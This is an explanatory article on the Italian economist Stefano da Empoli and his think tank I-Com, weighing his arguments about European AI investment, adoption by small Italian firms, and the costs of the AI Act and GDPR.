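# Stefano da Empoli on competitiveness and regulation in European AI policy

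## Who is Stefano da Empoli, and what does he argue about Europe and AI?

Stefano da Empoli is an Italian economist who since 2019 has written and testified about what artificial intelligence (AI) could do for the Italian and European economies. He is president of the Istituto per la Competitività (I-Com), a think tank with offices in Rome and Brussels, and according to I-Com's *About us* he also teaches political economy and economic policy at Roma Tre University. He argues that Europe invests too little in AI and risks regulating it too heavily, and that a country like Italy has most to gain from getting ordinary firms to use it. He is not Giuliano da Empoli, the essayist and novelist who wrote *The Wizard of the Kremlin*.

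Da Empoli came to AI from economics. On 23 July 2020, he testified to two Senate committees for the Senato della Repubblica's *Indagine conoscitiva sull’intelligenza artificiale* (2020), and told them he would keep mainly to the economic side because that was his field. From 2018 to 2020 he sat on the Italian government's expert group on AI, according to MCC Feszt's *Stefano da Empoli* (2024), a speaker's biography from a Hungarian festival. The group worked at the Ministry of Economic Development, and its proposals for a national strategy had come out three weeks before the hearing. He is also a member of the European AI Alliance, but this is weaker evidence of his standing because the Alliance is an open forum in which the European Commission collects views on AI policy.

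### I-Com and its partners

Da Empoli founded I-Com in 2005 with a group of scholars, professionals and managers. Its staff organise conferences and produce studies, position papers and draft bills on digitalisation, energy, innovation, health and institutions. The institute claims "absolute independence from political parties" in its *Mission*. That claim does not cover companies, and the same statement provides for work "upon request from partners". An undated I-Com brochure has a heading for corporate members and includes consultancy among the institute's main activities. Neither document gives financial amounts.

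Tobacco Tactics' *Institute for Competitiveness (I-Com)*, part of a University of Bath project that tracks the tobacco industry's allies, reports that I-Com's website listed Amazon, Google, Huawei, Qualcomm and the energy company Enel as partners in October 2020. The list also included the EU office of British American Tobacco, which was no longer listed by early November. I-Com itself names its backers for particular pieces of work. It produced *L'impresa dell'IA* (2025), a study of AI in small Italian firms, with TeamSystem, a software company that sells AI and cloud services to such firms. In July 2025 it held its *Policy Breakfast on The impact of AI on EU competitiveness* (2025) with Microsoft. Ericsson, Open Fiber, WindTre and other telecoms companies were partners in the project behind a later I-Com report on networks, according to press coverage collected by Unidata (2026), which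 was also a partner.

On 25 September 2024 I-Com announced that it had signed *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*, an open letter whose signatories blamed "inconsistent regulatory decision making" for the risk of Europe falling further behind. I-Com described itself as standing "alongside Meta" in the initiative. Meta coordinated the letter, as MediaPost's *Criteo, Ericsson, Meta, Others Sign Open Letter To EU On AI Regulation* reported.

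Several of I-Com's partners sell the cloud services, networks and AI tools that the institute recommends adopting, and some must comply with the rules that its letter criticised. These ties are a reason to treat I-Com's own estimates, especially of AI's potential value to the economy, as those of an interested party until someone without that interest has reproduced them. The ties do not prove that the partners dictate the institute's conclusions, and official statistics that I-Com repeats need less caution.

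### Two books and a distinction

Da Empoli's first book on AI was *Intelligenza artificiale: ultima chiamata. Il Sistema Italia alla prova del futuro* ("Artificial intelligence: last call. The Italian system put to the test of the future"), published in 2019 by Egea, the publishing house of Bocconi University in Milan (Mocavini, 2020, *Nota bibliografica su S. DA EMPOLI, Intelligenza artificiale*). Its central claim, as da Empoli summarised it for the senators the next year, is that developers and adopters of AI need different policies, with more and better investment on a European scale for developers and help that reaches even the smallest firms for adopters.

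The second, *L'economia di ChatGPT. Tra false paure e veri rischi* ("The economics of ChatGPT: between false fears and real risks"), came out with the same publisher in 2023. In it, da Empoli argues against both people who expect machines to replace humans with catastrophic results and people who seize on every chatbot error to dismiss the technology. In *AI?*, an interview with Masotti for Bocconi University, he said it is better to work out what to ask of generative AI and what answers to expect. According to I-Com's summary of the book, generative AI gives the United States a clear advantage over China, Europe lags although many of the scientists involved come from there, and Italy still lacks a real strategy with its own budget.

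His later arguments rest mainly on the first book's distinction between developing AI and adopting it. He uses "development" for the supply of AI, from research to finished products, and "adoption" for the demand from firms and public bodies that will use AI without ever making it. In 2020 he told the Senato della Repubblica that Italy was, for the time being, mostly on the demand side. He said its elite of AI producers would remain a very small share of companies however much it grew, while in theory every company, including the many tiny ones, would have to adopt AI.

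Da Empoli favours concentrating AI development, and he backed a single national institute for AI research, but he wants help with adoption to be available close to firms. The Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020 called for one AI-specialised "digital innovation hub", a centre that helps firms take up digital tools, in each member state. Da Empoli thought this too modest for a country with so many scattered small businesses. He proposed light local branches, built on existing structures, to advise firms and train their staff, starting with managers.

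Developing technology in Europe and getting firms to adopt it quickly can be conflicting aims. A European cloud industry would be good for development, but adoption would suffer if European suppliers charged small firms more or served them worse than non-European suppliers already did. Da Empoli said in 2020 that he would be the first to welcome European suppliers, so long as quality stayed high and costs low. That position also suited Amazon and Google, which were I-Com partners that year, but the trade-off is real, and anyone who wants Europe to buy European has to address it.

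Da Empoli's stress on adoption rests on his view of AI as a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for one that finds uses across the whole economy. He classed AI this way in 2020 and repeated the common comparison with electricity, which people use for any activity without a thought. In a few years, he suggested, they would probably treat AI the same way. If he is right, most of the benefit should go to AI's users, as it did with electric power.

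By 2023 he was also contrasting AI with electricity. He told Masotti that generative AI would spread faster than electricity or information technology had because it needs no huge investment in infrastructure, though it does require people to rethink how they organise work. He is right about infrastructure for a firm that rents a chatbot, but not for the companies that train and run the models, which need data centres. In a later report, I-Com (2025) estimated that data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity and projected that their consumption could grow by as much as 127% by 2030.

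### The AI Act

The rules in question are mainly those of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets duties for AI systems according to the risk of their use. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and show that the system complies before selling it. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure duties, while most other uses, such as spam filters, face almost no duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks. These models, such as GPT-4, were called foundation models in the debates of 2023. Their providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model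 poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also evaluate and reduce serious dangers, report incidents and secure the model against attack. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under its original timetable, the bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were to follow in August 2026, and those for AI inside products already subject to EU safety law in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which simplifies and delays parts of the Act, and the EU adopted it in 2026.

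### The argument in five premises

Da Empoli made his case over several years and to different audiences. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. AI will drive productivity. He told Masotti that productivity remains the basis of an efficient economy and that Italy's decline over thirty years is closely linked to its stagnation. Da Empoli (2023), in *Indagine conoscitiva sul rapporto tra Intelligenza Artificiale e mondo del lavoro*, his testimony to the labour committee of the Chamber of Deputies, cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI could add between 0.1% and 0.6% a year to labour productivity growth up to 2040. The top of that range is six times the bottom, and where the result falls depends on how fast firms adopt the technology and what workers do with the time it frees. He attached a condition of his own: employers who treat AI as a substitute for workers risk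 high unemployment or squeezed wages, while those who treat it as a complement can make both sides better off.

2. Europe has the research but not the investment. In his 2020 testimony to the Senato della Repubblica he put Europe ahead of its rivals in publications and leading AI scientists, though he warned that the scientists were starting to leave. Private investment in the five largest European countries, on the figures he showed, came to less than a tenth of the American or the Chinese total.

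3. Only European scale can close the gap in development. In the same hearing he said that without European alliances on large projects, big enough to create critical mass, "we will lose the challenge at global level". Italy on its own would get nowhere. His idea of Europe was wider than the EU, since he also wanted a partnership with the United Kingdom after Brexit.

4. Most firms will gain through adoption. This too dates from the 2020 hearing, and in the interview on his second book he added a reason for optimism about small Italian firms. They are short of capital, but generative AI asks for little; few people decide in them, and family owners tend to think long-term. Masotti objected that ageing owners and poor management had blocked change in just such firms. Da Empoli granted the point, and said it was why his book ends with a proposal to pay first for an assessment of each firm's technological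 readiness, before any money goes on equipment or training.

5. Rules that are too heavy or unclear slow both development and adoption. He stated the two halves in different years. In 2020, before the Commission had proposed the AI Act, he asked for a clear framework that would not burden products containing AI far more than products without it, because small firms would then hold back from innovating. In the interview with Masotti, which took place while the EU was still debating how to treat foundation models, he turned to development: if the EU regulated those models too rigidly, it would slow innovation and damage its own companies on international markets.

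The fifth premise is the easiest to overstate, because da Empoli did not conclude from it that Europe should leave AI unregulated. He told the senators in 2020 that he agreed entirely with the White Paper's pairing of investment with rules. He especially praised the idea of stricter rules for riskier applications, which later became the core of the AI Act. His disagreement is about how much regulation there should be and how clear it should be, and he gave the senators no way to measure how much is too much. A supporter of the AI Act could accept all five premises and still think the law well judged.

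He also told Masotti that Europe regulates more readily than it invests because national governments fiercely guard their control of industrial policy, which makes it easier for Brussels to write rules than to spend. In his view, success with earlier laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation then encouraged a belief in the Brussels Effect, the spread of EU rules beyond Europe as other countries or multinational firms adopt them. On this account, weak investment and eager regulation both result from how the EU divides its powers. That division also makes the European scale he calls for harder to reach, because national governments would have to pool money they are reluctant to give up.

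His 2025 statements keep the same structure but put more emphasis on adoption. At the June launch of a study I-Com produced with TeamSystem, he said that at the current pace "we will not hit the 2030 targets", and he called for public incentives combined with training and support, first of all for firms with fewer than 50 employees. The study's main estimate is about €1.3 trillion in extra revenue if 60% of Italian firms with more than ten workers used at least one AI technology by 2030. This estimate needs an independent check because TeamSystem sells the product. The study also found that firms using AI in 2024 earned 12% more than others of similar size, sector and region, but firms that were already doing well may have been more likely to buy AI.

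Da Empoli's picture of Italy changed between 2020 and 2025, from middling readiness for AI to low use of it. In his Senate testimony, he reported that Italy ranked 13th of 28 countries in an I-Com index of AI readiness, with skills as its main weakness. According to I-Com, the study he presented at the July 2025 event with Microsoft found that 8.2% of Italian firms used AI, against an EU average of about 13.5%. That placed Italy fourth from last among the 27 members. In the June study, 67.4% of the firms already using AI named a lack of internal skills as the main obstacle. Those answers fit his call for training better than his warning about rules, although the firms gave them before the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems took effect.

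## How far behind is Europe in AI investment, and what does he want it to spend on?

Da Empoli based his 2020 case for more European spending on estimates of private investment in AI companies in 2018. The figures he gave the Senato della Repubblica were $18.7 billion for the United States, $14.35 billion for China and $1.255 billion for the five largest European countries, including Italy. American investment was about 15 times the European figure, and Chinese investment about 11 times. A 2019 count found 41 AI "unicorns", start-ups worth more than $1 billion, of which 18 were American, 17 Chinese and one European.

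He named only Italy among the five countries. The United Kingdom was probably not one of them, since he said their total nearly equalled Britain's alone and went on to argue for a partnership with Britain after Brexit. If the five had included Britain, the other four would have had almost no investment, but Dealroom, a firm that tracks start-up funding, put 2018 investment at $1.3 billion in Britain, $400 million in France and $300 million in Germany, according to City A.M.'s *UK AI sector funding hits record £1bn for 2018* (2019). Adding Dealroom's British figure to his total would cut the American lead from 15 to 1 to about 7 to 1.

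He took his numbers from Stanford University's annual survey of AI. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) shows a smaller gap when more of Europe is counted. AI start-ups in 29 European countries raised $4.6 billion in the year to July 2019, against $16.6 billion in China and $19.8 billion in the United States, about four times the European total. Stanford HAI's technical appendix lists Britain, Switzerland and Norway among the 29. Da Empoli described his figure accurately, but it compared only part of Europe with the whole of the United States.

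### The gap in 2025

The gap with the United States has grown since then, and Europe has passed China on the same measure. The newest figures are in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

| Period | Europe counted as | US ($bn) | China ($bn) | Europe ($bn) | US total as a multiple of Europe's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Five large countries | 18.7 | 14.35 | 1.255 | 14.9 |
| July 2018 to July 2019 | 29 countries | 19.8 | 16.6 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
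| 2025 | Europe as a whole | 285.9 | 12.4 | 20.9 | 13.7 |

The second and third rows make the fairer comparison, though their definitions differ a little. Most of the widening happened in 2025, when private AI investment grew by 160% in the United States and by 7% in Europe. This implies that the American total was less than six times the European one in 2024. A few very large deals account for much of the jump. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round was nearly twice what all of Europe's private AI companies raised that year, so the ratio could fall if such rounds become rarer. In generative AI alone, American companies raised $163.6 billion and European ones $3.2 billion.

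Europe's lead over China is much less solid than it looks. Between the last two rows of the table, private investment more than quadrupled in Europe and fell by a quarter in China. But these figures exclude listed companies, firms' internal research, capital spending and public funds, according to Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026). The Chinese state invests through "guidance funds", which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford HAI. The figures also leave out a great deal of American spending. Google alone reported more than $150 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, so the true American lead over Europe is probably larger than 14 to 1.

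Italy was not among the 15 countries with the most private AI investment in 2025. Sweden, in 15th place, had $970 million. Italy had 38 newly funded AI companies, compared with 92 in Germany and 84 in France. The Belfer Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, found that Italy was strong in AI research but had no major developer of foundation models, and that its start-ups had yet to grow internationally.

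### China's progress with less private money

Da Empoli did not expect China to do especially well in generative AI. When Masotti asked him in 2023 whether the technology could tilt the balance towards America, he said it exposed structural limits in the system Beijing had built. Censorship restricts what goes into a model and so what a chatbot can produce, though he thought this mattered less for software code. Most of the internet text developers use to train models is in English, which favours the United States. He also said that America and its allies, starting with Taiwan, control the supply of the most advanced chips. Outside generative AI he saw a Chinese advantage, because less concern for privacy makes it easier to build applications on personal data.

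Censorship and language have held Chinese developers back less than he expected. DeepSeek's R1 model briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and in the 2026 AI Index the American lead in performance was under three percentage points, as The Next Web (2026) reported. American firms also use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a congressional report that names Airbnb and DoorDash among the users. Language was a weak barrier from the start because Chinese companies can train on English text too. Censorship may still hurt performance on politically sensitive subjects, which an overall score can miss.

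His point about chips has held up better. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. There is only weak evidence for his point about privacy. According to Stanford HAI, facial recognition was the second most common field among Chinese AI start-ups funded in 2018–19 and was not in the top five in America or Europe. Loose privacy rules could explain this, but demand from the Chinese state could explain it equally well.

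The Chinese case gives Europe a reason not to judge technological rank by private investment totals alone. It doesn't show that a country can reach the frontier cheaply, because nobody outside China knows how much public money went into the effort.

### What he would spend the money on

The start-up data give some support to da Empoli's call for large joint European AI projects. Stanford HAI counted 993 funded AI start-ups in Europe in 2018–19 and 1,749 in the United States, a much narrower gap than in funding. The average European company raised $4.7 million, the average American one $11.3 million and the average Chinese one $34.1 million. Europe was producing companies but funding them less. Pooled public projects would not automatically fix that, because private investors decide how much a growing company can raise.

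Development also includes the national AI institute he backed, and more doctorates and specialists whom companies could hire. He also wanted much broader training, and told the Senato della Repubblica that every degree course should include something on AI because lawyers, doctors and journalists will need to know how to question AI systems and interpret their results. He thought rigid university curricula were a bigger obstacle to this than cost.

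Senator Tiraboschi asked what it would cost to close the skills gap and then keep the workforce up to date. Da Empoli replied that I-Com had made no specific estimate, and that one would be hard to produce because AI training is part of a wider training effort. His answer is fair on method, but without a sum attached to "invest more", nobody can say whether a later EU programme meets his demand.

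Tiraboschi also asked why he wanted local branches of the innovation hubs when Germany, by her account, had a single AI centre. He replied that firms use training and advice less when it is further away. In response to her point about hotels, he suggested reaching even the smallest ones with training and advice, while associations or networks of hotels took on the more sophisticated AI services.

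He also favoured helping firms to buy technology. He said Italian companies have innovated since the war mainly by buying machinery, and he credited the tax incentives in the government's Industry 4.0 plan with much of their recent progress. By June 2025 the emphasis had moved from machinery to software subscriptions. The study that I-Com produced with TeamSystem, which sells such subscriptions, recommended incentives suited to software "as a service", simpler access to the successor scheme (Transizione 5.0), and training for the people who run small firms. Subscriptions suit firms that are short of capital because they spread the cost over time.

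### Cheap cloud or European cloud

His two aims conflict over cloud computing. He would welcome a European cloud only if small firms did not have to pay more for it or get worse service. But technological sovereignty, Europe's ability to run and control the technology it depends on, may require higher prices or worse service for a time.

A cloud provider with many customers can spread the cost of its data centres and software across them, so it can offer more for less. European providers that start small will tend to be more expensive or more limited, and they will stay small if every customer takes the best offer available today. That choice is sensible for each firm, but no single firm has reason to consider the risk that a whole economy comes to rely on a few foreign suppliers, which could raise their prices or have to obey their own government in a dispute. Requiring firms to buy European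 would address that risk, but it would raise costs for the small businesses da Empoli most wants to help.

His solution was to improve European supply. In his 2020 testimony he linked sovereignty to better investment and to rules that reflect European values, but he did not ask for a preference for European sellers. When another senator, Croatti, asked whether Italy would end up "colonised" by technology made elsewhere, da Empoli gave no direct answer. Replying to the chair about rivalry between member states, he said that Europe starts further behind because it has no big technology companies like the American and Chinese ones, but that it has strengths in industry. Relying on better investment is coherent, because public money would make European suppliers good enough to win customers who stay free to choose. But it is slow and gives a government no way to tell when dependence has gone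 too far. A government could ease the conflict by buying European for its own sensitive data, which would give local suppliers steady demand without raising small firms' costs, though taxpayers would pay the extra cost.

### Strong in supercomputers, weak in use

I-Com's *The impact of AI on EU competitiveness, investments and sustainability*, which da Empoli presented in Brussels in July 2025 at an event with Microsoft, found the same imbalance within Italy. According to the study, Italy stands out worldwide for its 14 supercomputers and for the computing power of one of them, Leonardo, in Bologna. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) likewise ranks Italy fourth in the world for computing power, with Leonardo the tenth most powerful machine as of November 2025. I-Com also called Italy's record on cloud computing highly satisfactory in both adoption and market value, though neither measure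 shows how much of that market European suppliers hold.

Use of AI by firms was the weak point, at 8.2% against an EU average of 13.48%. I-Com's ties to Microsoft are no reason to doubt these figures, which match the Eurostat data for 2024 in ANSA's *13.5% of EU companies use AI, up 5.5%* (2025). The figures count firms with at least ten workers that use at least one AI technology, so a company that barely uses a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its production around AI.

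Those figures were out of date within a year. In 2025 the Italian figure doubled to 16.4% and the EU average rose to 20%, according to *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a digest of Eurostat's results by the telecoms company TIM. Italian firms' adoption rate therefore rose from about 61% of the EU average to 82%. Denmark, at 42%, was still far ahead of both, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, usage among enterprises doubles* placed Italy 18th in the EU.

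The jump weakens his June 2025 warning that Italy would miss its 2030 targets "at the current pace". I-Com uses a target of 60% of firms. At the 2023–24 pace of just over three percentage points a year, Italy would have reached about 27% by 2030, so he was right on the numbers he had. At the 2024–25 pace, it would reach about 57%. Neither projection is very reliable, and nor are two more striking ones that I-Com (2025) published that October, which showed Italy meeting the EU target for digitalising small firms in 2152 and the one for digital skills in 2481 at current rates. Projections based on a few slow years cannot allow for a year like 2025.

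Newer figures still support his concern for small firms. Use of AI rose from 32.5% to 53.1% among Italian firms with at least 250 workers and from 7.7% to 15.7% among small and medium-sized ones, according to 9colonne's *Use of artificial intelligence in Italian businesses doubles in 2025*. The gap widened from 24.8 to 37.4 percentage points, even though the smaller firms doubled their rate.

Official statistics also support spending on skills, and more strongly than I-Com's own survey does. That survey reached 156 small and medium-sized firms through the employers' federation Confindustria, and a third of them already used AI, several times the national rate for firms of that size. The often-quoted 67.4% who named skills as the main obstacle were therefore about two-thirds of some 50 firms that were unusually keen to adopt AI. According to 9colonne, Istat, the national statistics office,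 found that a lack of skills stopped more than 60% of the firms that had considered AI but did not adopt it. In 2023, 45.8% of Italians had at least basic digital skills, against 55.5% across the EU and a 2030 target of 80%, according to Reuters' *Just 8% of Italian enterprises using AI, many people lack digital know-how* (2025).

I-Com's estimate of the value of AI adoption is much shakier. Its researchers measured a 12% revenue advantage for AI users in Istat data on about 18,000 firms, then scaled it up to €1.3 trillion. For a 12% gain to reach that figure, the firms that gain it must have revenues of almost €11 trillion, roughly five times Italy's annual GDP. The total can make sense only as a sum over several years, and quoting it as a yearly gain badly overstates the benefit. Revenue that one Italian firm wins from another also adds nothing to the economy as a whole.

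### What the EU has committed

Since 2025 the EU has promised money on the scale da Empoli asked for, though the largest sums are targets. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion, including €150 billion from companies and investors. The plan set aside €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training advanced models. In October 2025 the Commission added the Apply AI Strategy, with about €1 billion to encourage the use of AI in industry and public services.

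"Mobilise" covers private pledges and money from existing EU budgets, and it does not mean that any money has been paid. European private investment in AI grew by only about $1.4 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, so little of the promised €150 billion had appeared in those figures, though they exclude data centre construction. Italian politicians have made similar announcements. In June 2025 Federico Mollicone, who chairs the culture committee of the Chamber of Deputies, said that a government bill would provide €1 billion for AI and put Italy alongside France and Germany, according to press coverage collected by I-Com.

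The "AI factories", supercomputing centres that offer computing power and support to researchers and firms, provide firmer evidence of delivery. The European Commission's *Piano d'azione per il continente dell'IA* (2025), the Italian text of its AI Continent Action Plan, lists 13 of them. Finland's factory involves Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland and includes a new supercomputer, which is close to the pooled project da Empoli had in mind. But the money is spread across 13 sites, and a few gigafactories would come nearer to his idea of critical mass. Italy's factory, IT4LIA, opened in September 2025 with national and EU funding to give businesses access to its computing power, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry. Italy also now has AI4I, an institute for AI in industry that resembles the national institute he supported.

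In the same plan, the European Commission counts flourishing start-ups and scale-ups (young companies that need large sums to grow) among Europe's strengths. The investment figures make that hard to accept for scale-ups. The new programmes also divide money differently from the way da Empoli recommends for Italy. Going by the headline sums, the EU set aside about 20 times as much for gigafactories as for the Apply AI Strategy, and extra computing power does little for a small firm with nobody trained to use it.

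## Does European regulation hold back AI, as he argues?

Da Empoli first criticised European AI regulation while supporting the European Commission's overall plan. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 combined an "ecosystem of excellence" (investment and research) with an "ecosystem of trust" (rules). That July, he endorsed the plan before the Italian Senate, including its stricter rules for riskier uses. But he objected to one clause, asked for a limit on the extra duties for products containing AI, and warned in general terms against over-regulation.

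### What he wanted changed in 2020

The clause was an exception to the European Commission's proposed two-part test for high-risk AI. An application would be high-risk if it belonged to a sector where serious risks are common, such as healthcare or transport, and its particular use was also risky. Software that schedules hospital appointments would meet the first condition but not the second, so the new duties would not apply to it. Because the law would list the sectors in full, a company could check whether its own was included.

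In "exceptional instances", however, a use could be high-risk whatever its sector. The Commission's examples were recruitment and remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, and it said it might consider other uses affecting consumer rights. Da Empoli said this made the rules very ambiguous and needed a tighter definition. He was right about the drafting, because although a company selling hiring software knew the rules would cover it, one selling software that sets personalised prices could not tell whether they would.

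The AI Act dropped the sector test and lists high-risk uses instead, but it lets the Commission add to the list. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, argues that this power unsettles investors, who may fund a product expecting it to be low-risk and then see new duties destroy the business case. The power is narrower than the 2020 clause, which answers part of da Empoli's objection. The Commission can add only uses in areas the Act already names, and only if they are at least as dangerous as those on the list.

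His request about products concerned the choice between a version with AI and one without. He accepted that the AI version needs particular care, but feared that much heavier duties would put small firms off it.

Suppose a small manufacturer of industrial saws is choosing how to stop the blade when a hand comes too close. It could use a simple light barrier, or a camera and a trained model that recognises hands. The model causes fewer false stops, so customers will pay €2,000 more per saw. The company expects to sell 100 saws, which would bring in an extra €200,000, and the model costs €120,000 more to develop than the barrier, so choosing AI would earn it €80,000. If the additional legal duties cost €100,000 in testing, paperwork and outside certification, it would lose €20,000, so it builds the light barrier. A competitor that sells 1,000 saws would take in an extra €2 million and could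 easily cover the same €100,000. These figures are invented, but much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs most on firms with few sales.

The example also shows why the two saws should not face identical rules. The model might fail to recognise a dark glove that never appeared in its training data, and the worker would be injured. The extra duties are fair if they match the extra danger. The Act, as passed in 2024, partly reflects this. It treats AI as high-risk when it acts as a safety component in a machine that needs outside certification, but not when it only predicts when the blade will wear out. His complaint is therefore least convincing for the products the law regulates most heavily, because they can injure someone.

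### The Brussels Effect

Da Empoli attributes Europe's preference for rules over investment to national governments keeping industrial policy for themselves. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a blog post from September 2025, gives a similar account and adds the incentives of officials. The EU's budget is about 1% of the bloc's gross national income and the EU has no direct power to tax, so an ambitious official makes a career by passing laws. The people who negotiated a law in detail are then reluctant to undo it. This explains why Brussels legislates so much, but it doesn't show that the laws are bad.

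The Brussels Effect gave the EU a further reason to move early. A company that sells worldwide often finds it cheaper to build one product to the strictest standard than to maintain several versions. If the European market is too big to abandon, the European rule becomes the global one. Da Empoli told Masotti that many people expected AI to follow this pattern, as data protection had, until generative AI changed the situation. While the EU was still debating, the United States was using executive orders and talks with companies, and taking that approach to other countries through the G7.

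The effect also weakens when a company can keep a product out of Europe for a while. Meyers reports that technology firms appear to have occasionally slowed or paused the release of AI features there, at least in part because of the AI Act. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through it, instead attributes the blocked applications to a dispute over the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms (Alfieri, *European rules an added value also for companies*). If he is right, Europeans are still waiting for products because of an EU law, which would support da Empoli's general complaint about regulation but weaken the case against the AI Act.

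### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

The Commission's draft of the AI Act regulated uses of AI but, as da Empoli explained to Masotti, had no rules for the underlying models. Yet a model such as GPT-4 can serve both high-risk and harmless uses. Da Empoli accepted that this was a problem, but thought rigid rules for the models would hurt European companies.

The rules bind everyone who sells in the EU, so it is not obvious why European companies would suffer more than others. One plausible reason is that a European start-up usually finds its first customers at home and has to comply before it has much revenue, while an American rival can grow in the United States first and deal with EU law once it can afford the lawyers. This disadvantage shrinks if the heaviest duties apply only to the largest models.

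Italian researchers saw the interests of European firms differently. Giannotti, Pedreschi, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*, an open letter of 26 November, asked the Italian government to support binding rules on foundation models. They wrote that large companies from outside Europe make most of the models, and smaller European firms build products on them. Without rules for the model makers, they argued, the smaller firms would be solely responsible for complying with the AI Act while having no control over the technology inside their products. The signatories wanted "lean but certain" regulation and thought voluntary codes inadequate because nobody can penalise a company for breaking one.

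For example, a ten-person company that sells a hiring tool built on GPT-4 must manage the risk of discrimination and document how its system works, because hiring is a high-risk use. But the company did not choose the model's training data and cannot inspect it. Requiring OpenAI to supply the information the company needs adds work for OpenAI once, but saves work for every small firm that builds on the model.

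The letter has the better argument if Italy is, as da Empoli describes it, a country of AI users with a small elite of developers. Most Italian firms stand to gain from rules that shift responsibility to the model makers, even if a few European developers lose. He and the signatories also disagree less than it seems, since he objected to rigid rules and they asked for lean ones.

The final Act came fairly close to the letter's request. Uuk and Tamkivi (2025) argue in *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards* that the Act's safety and security requirements cover about ten companies worldwide, all of which can afford them. But haste hurt the drafting. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter at the Commission, recalls that ChatGPT appeared when national governments were a week from settling their position, and that legislators then worked under enormous time pressure. Silicon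 Continent, which reports Mazzini's account, criticizes the hundreds of pages of non-binding guidelines, codes and templates that add ambiguity. Meyers points out that developers often train models on other models' output, so a provider may be unable to give the assurances the Act requires. Small firms downstream would then get less help than was promised in the letter.

Da Empoli continued to accept some regulation while the Act was passing into law. In March 2024 he was the first author of *Innovare con Intelligenza* (da Empoli, Compagnucci and colleagues, 2024), a set of guidelines for responsible AI in companies and public bodies. It describes governments as trying to seize AI's opportunities while reducing its risks to ethics, privacy and security. Six months later I-Com signed the open letter that Meta coordinated, which complained of inconsistent regulatory decisions. The two documents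 are compatible, but the letter's criticism was much sharper than da Empoli's had been in 2020.

### What the rules cost

The investment gap he showed the senators was from 2018. The Commission did not propose the AI Act until April 2021, and its first duties applied in February 2025, so the Act cannot have caused that gap. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) cannot explain much of it either, because the EU began enforcing it only in May 2018. The AI Act may still have made matters worse later, and older national and European rules may have contributed to the 2018 gap.

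The gap widened most in 2025, when the first duties took effect, but this is weak evidence against the Act because the jump came mainly from a few very large American deals. The Act might explain part of Europe's slow growth. The natural test would be to compare similar firms inside and outside the EU, though this would be imperfect because British and Swiss firms must also comply when they sell in the EU.

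The best-known estimate of the Act's cost is a forecast made before it became law. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, started from the Commission's own impact assessment and calculated that compliance would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years, reaching €10.9 billion a year by 2025. The estimate excludes indirect losses such as forgone investment. €10.9 billion is less than 0.1% of the EU's GDP, but more than half of what Europe's private AI companies raised in 2025.

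That forecast did not come true on schedule, because the duties for high-risk systems, the expensive part of the Act, did not yet apply in 2025. The think tank also assumed that the Act would designate more than a third of the non-financial economy, by value, as high-risk. But the Act classifies uses rather than sectors, and most uses of AI in a "risky" sector are harmless, such as a hospital's appointment system. Meyers expects high-risk uses to be a small minority. When critics disputed the estimate, the Center for Data Innovation accused them of ignoring the costs and trying to discredit anyone who raised them, but its reply did not establish how many systems will count as high-risk.

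In The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an industry association says that its members' compliance costs have risen by 13% in six years and that higher costs could cut AI investment by 20%. Consumer prices in the EU rose by more than a fifth over roughly the same period, so unless the association adjusted its figure for inflation, compliance costs fell in real terms. The 20% cut in investment is a warning, and nobody has observed a fall of that size.

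Decarolis and Firullo (2025), in *Unlocking growth*, reviewed existing studies of the GDPR's effects and interviewed experts from firms of different sizes and sectors. They conclude that the law strengthened formal privacy protection but raised the cost of data, reduced data flows across borders and slowed venture capital investment in data-intensive start-ups. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, has put the rise in data costs at 20% relative to American firms, according to Silicon Continent. Amazon paid for Decarolis and Firullo's work, and firms subject to a law have reasons to stress its burdens in interviews. The venture capital finding carries more weight than the interviews because it comes from published research. Decarolis and Firullo list the long-run effects on markets and overall welfare as open questions.

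The interviews are most useful on compliance costs. The experts said that working out what the GDPR required was their largest and most persistent expense, greater than building the technical systems. National authorities made this harder by interpreting the same text in different ways. The AI Act could cause the same problem because it also relies on broad principles, and Meyers points out that governments are assigning enforcement to different kinds of body. A data protection authority and a product safety authority may interpret the same duty differently.

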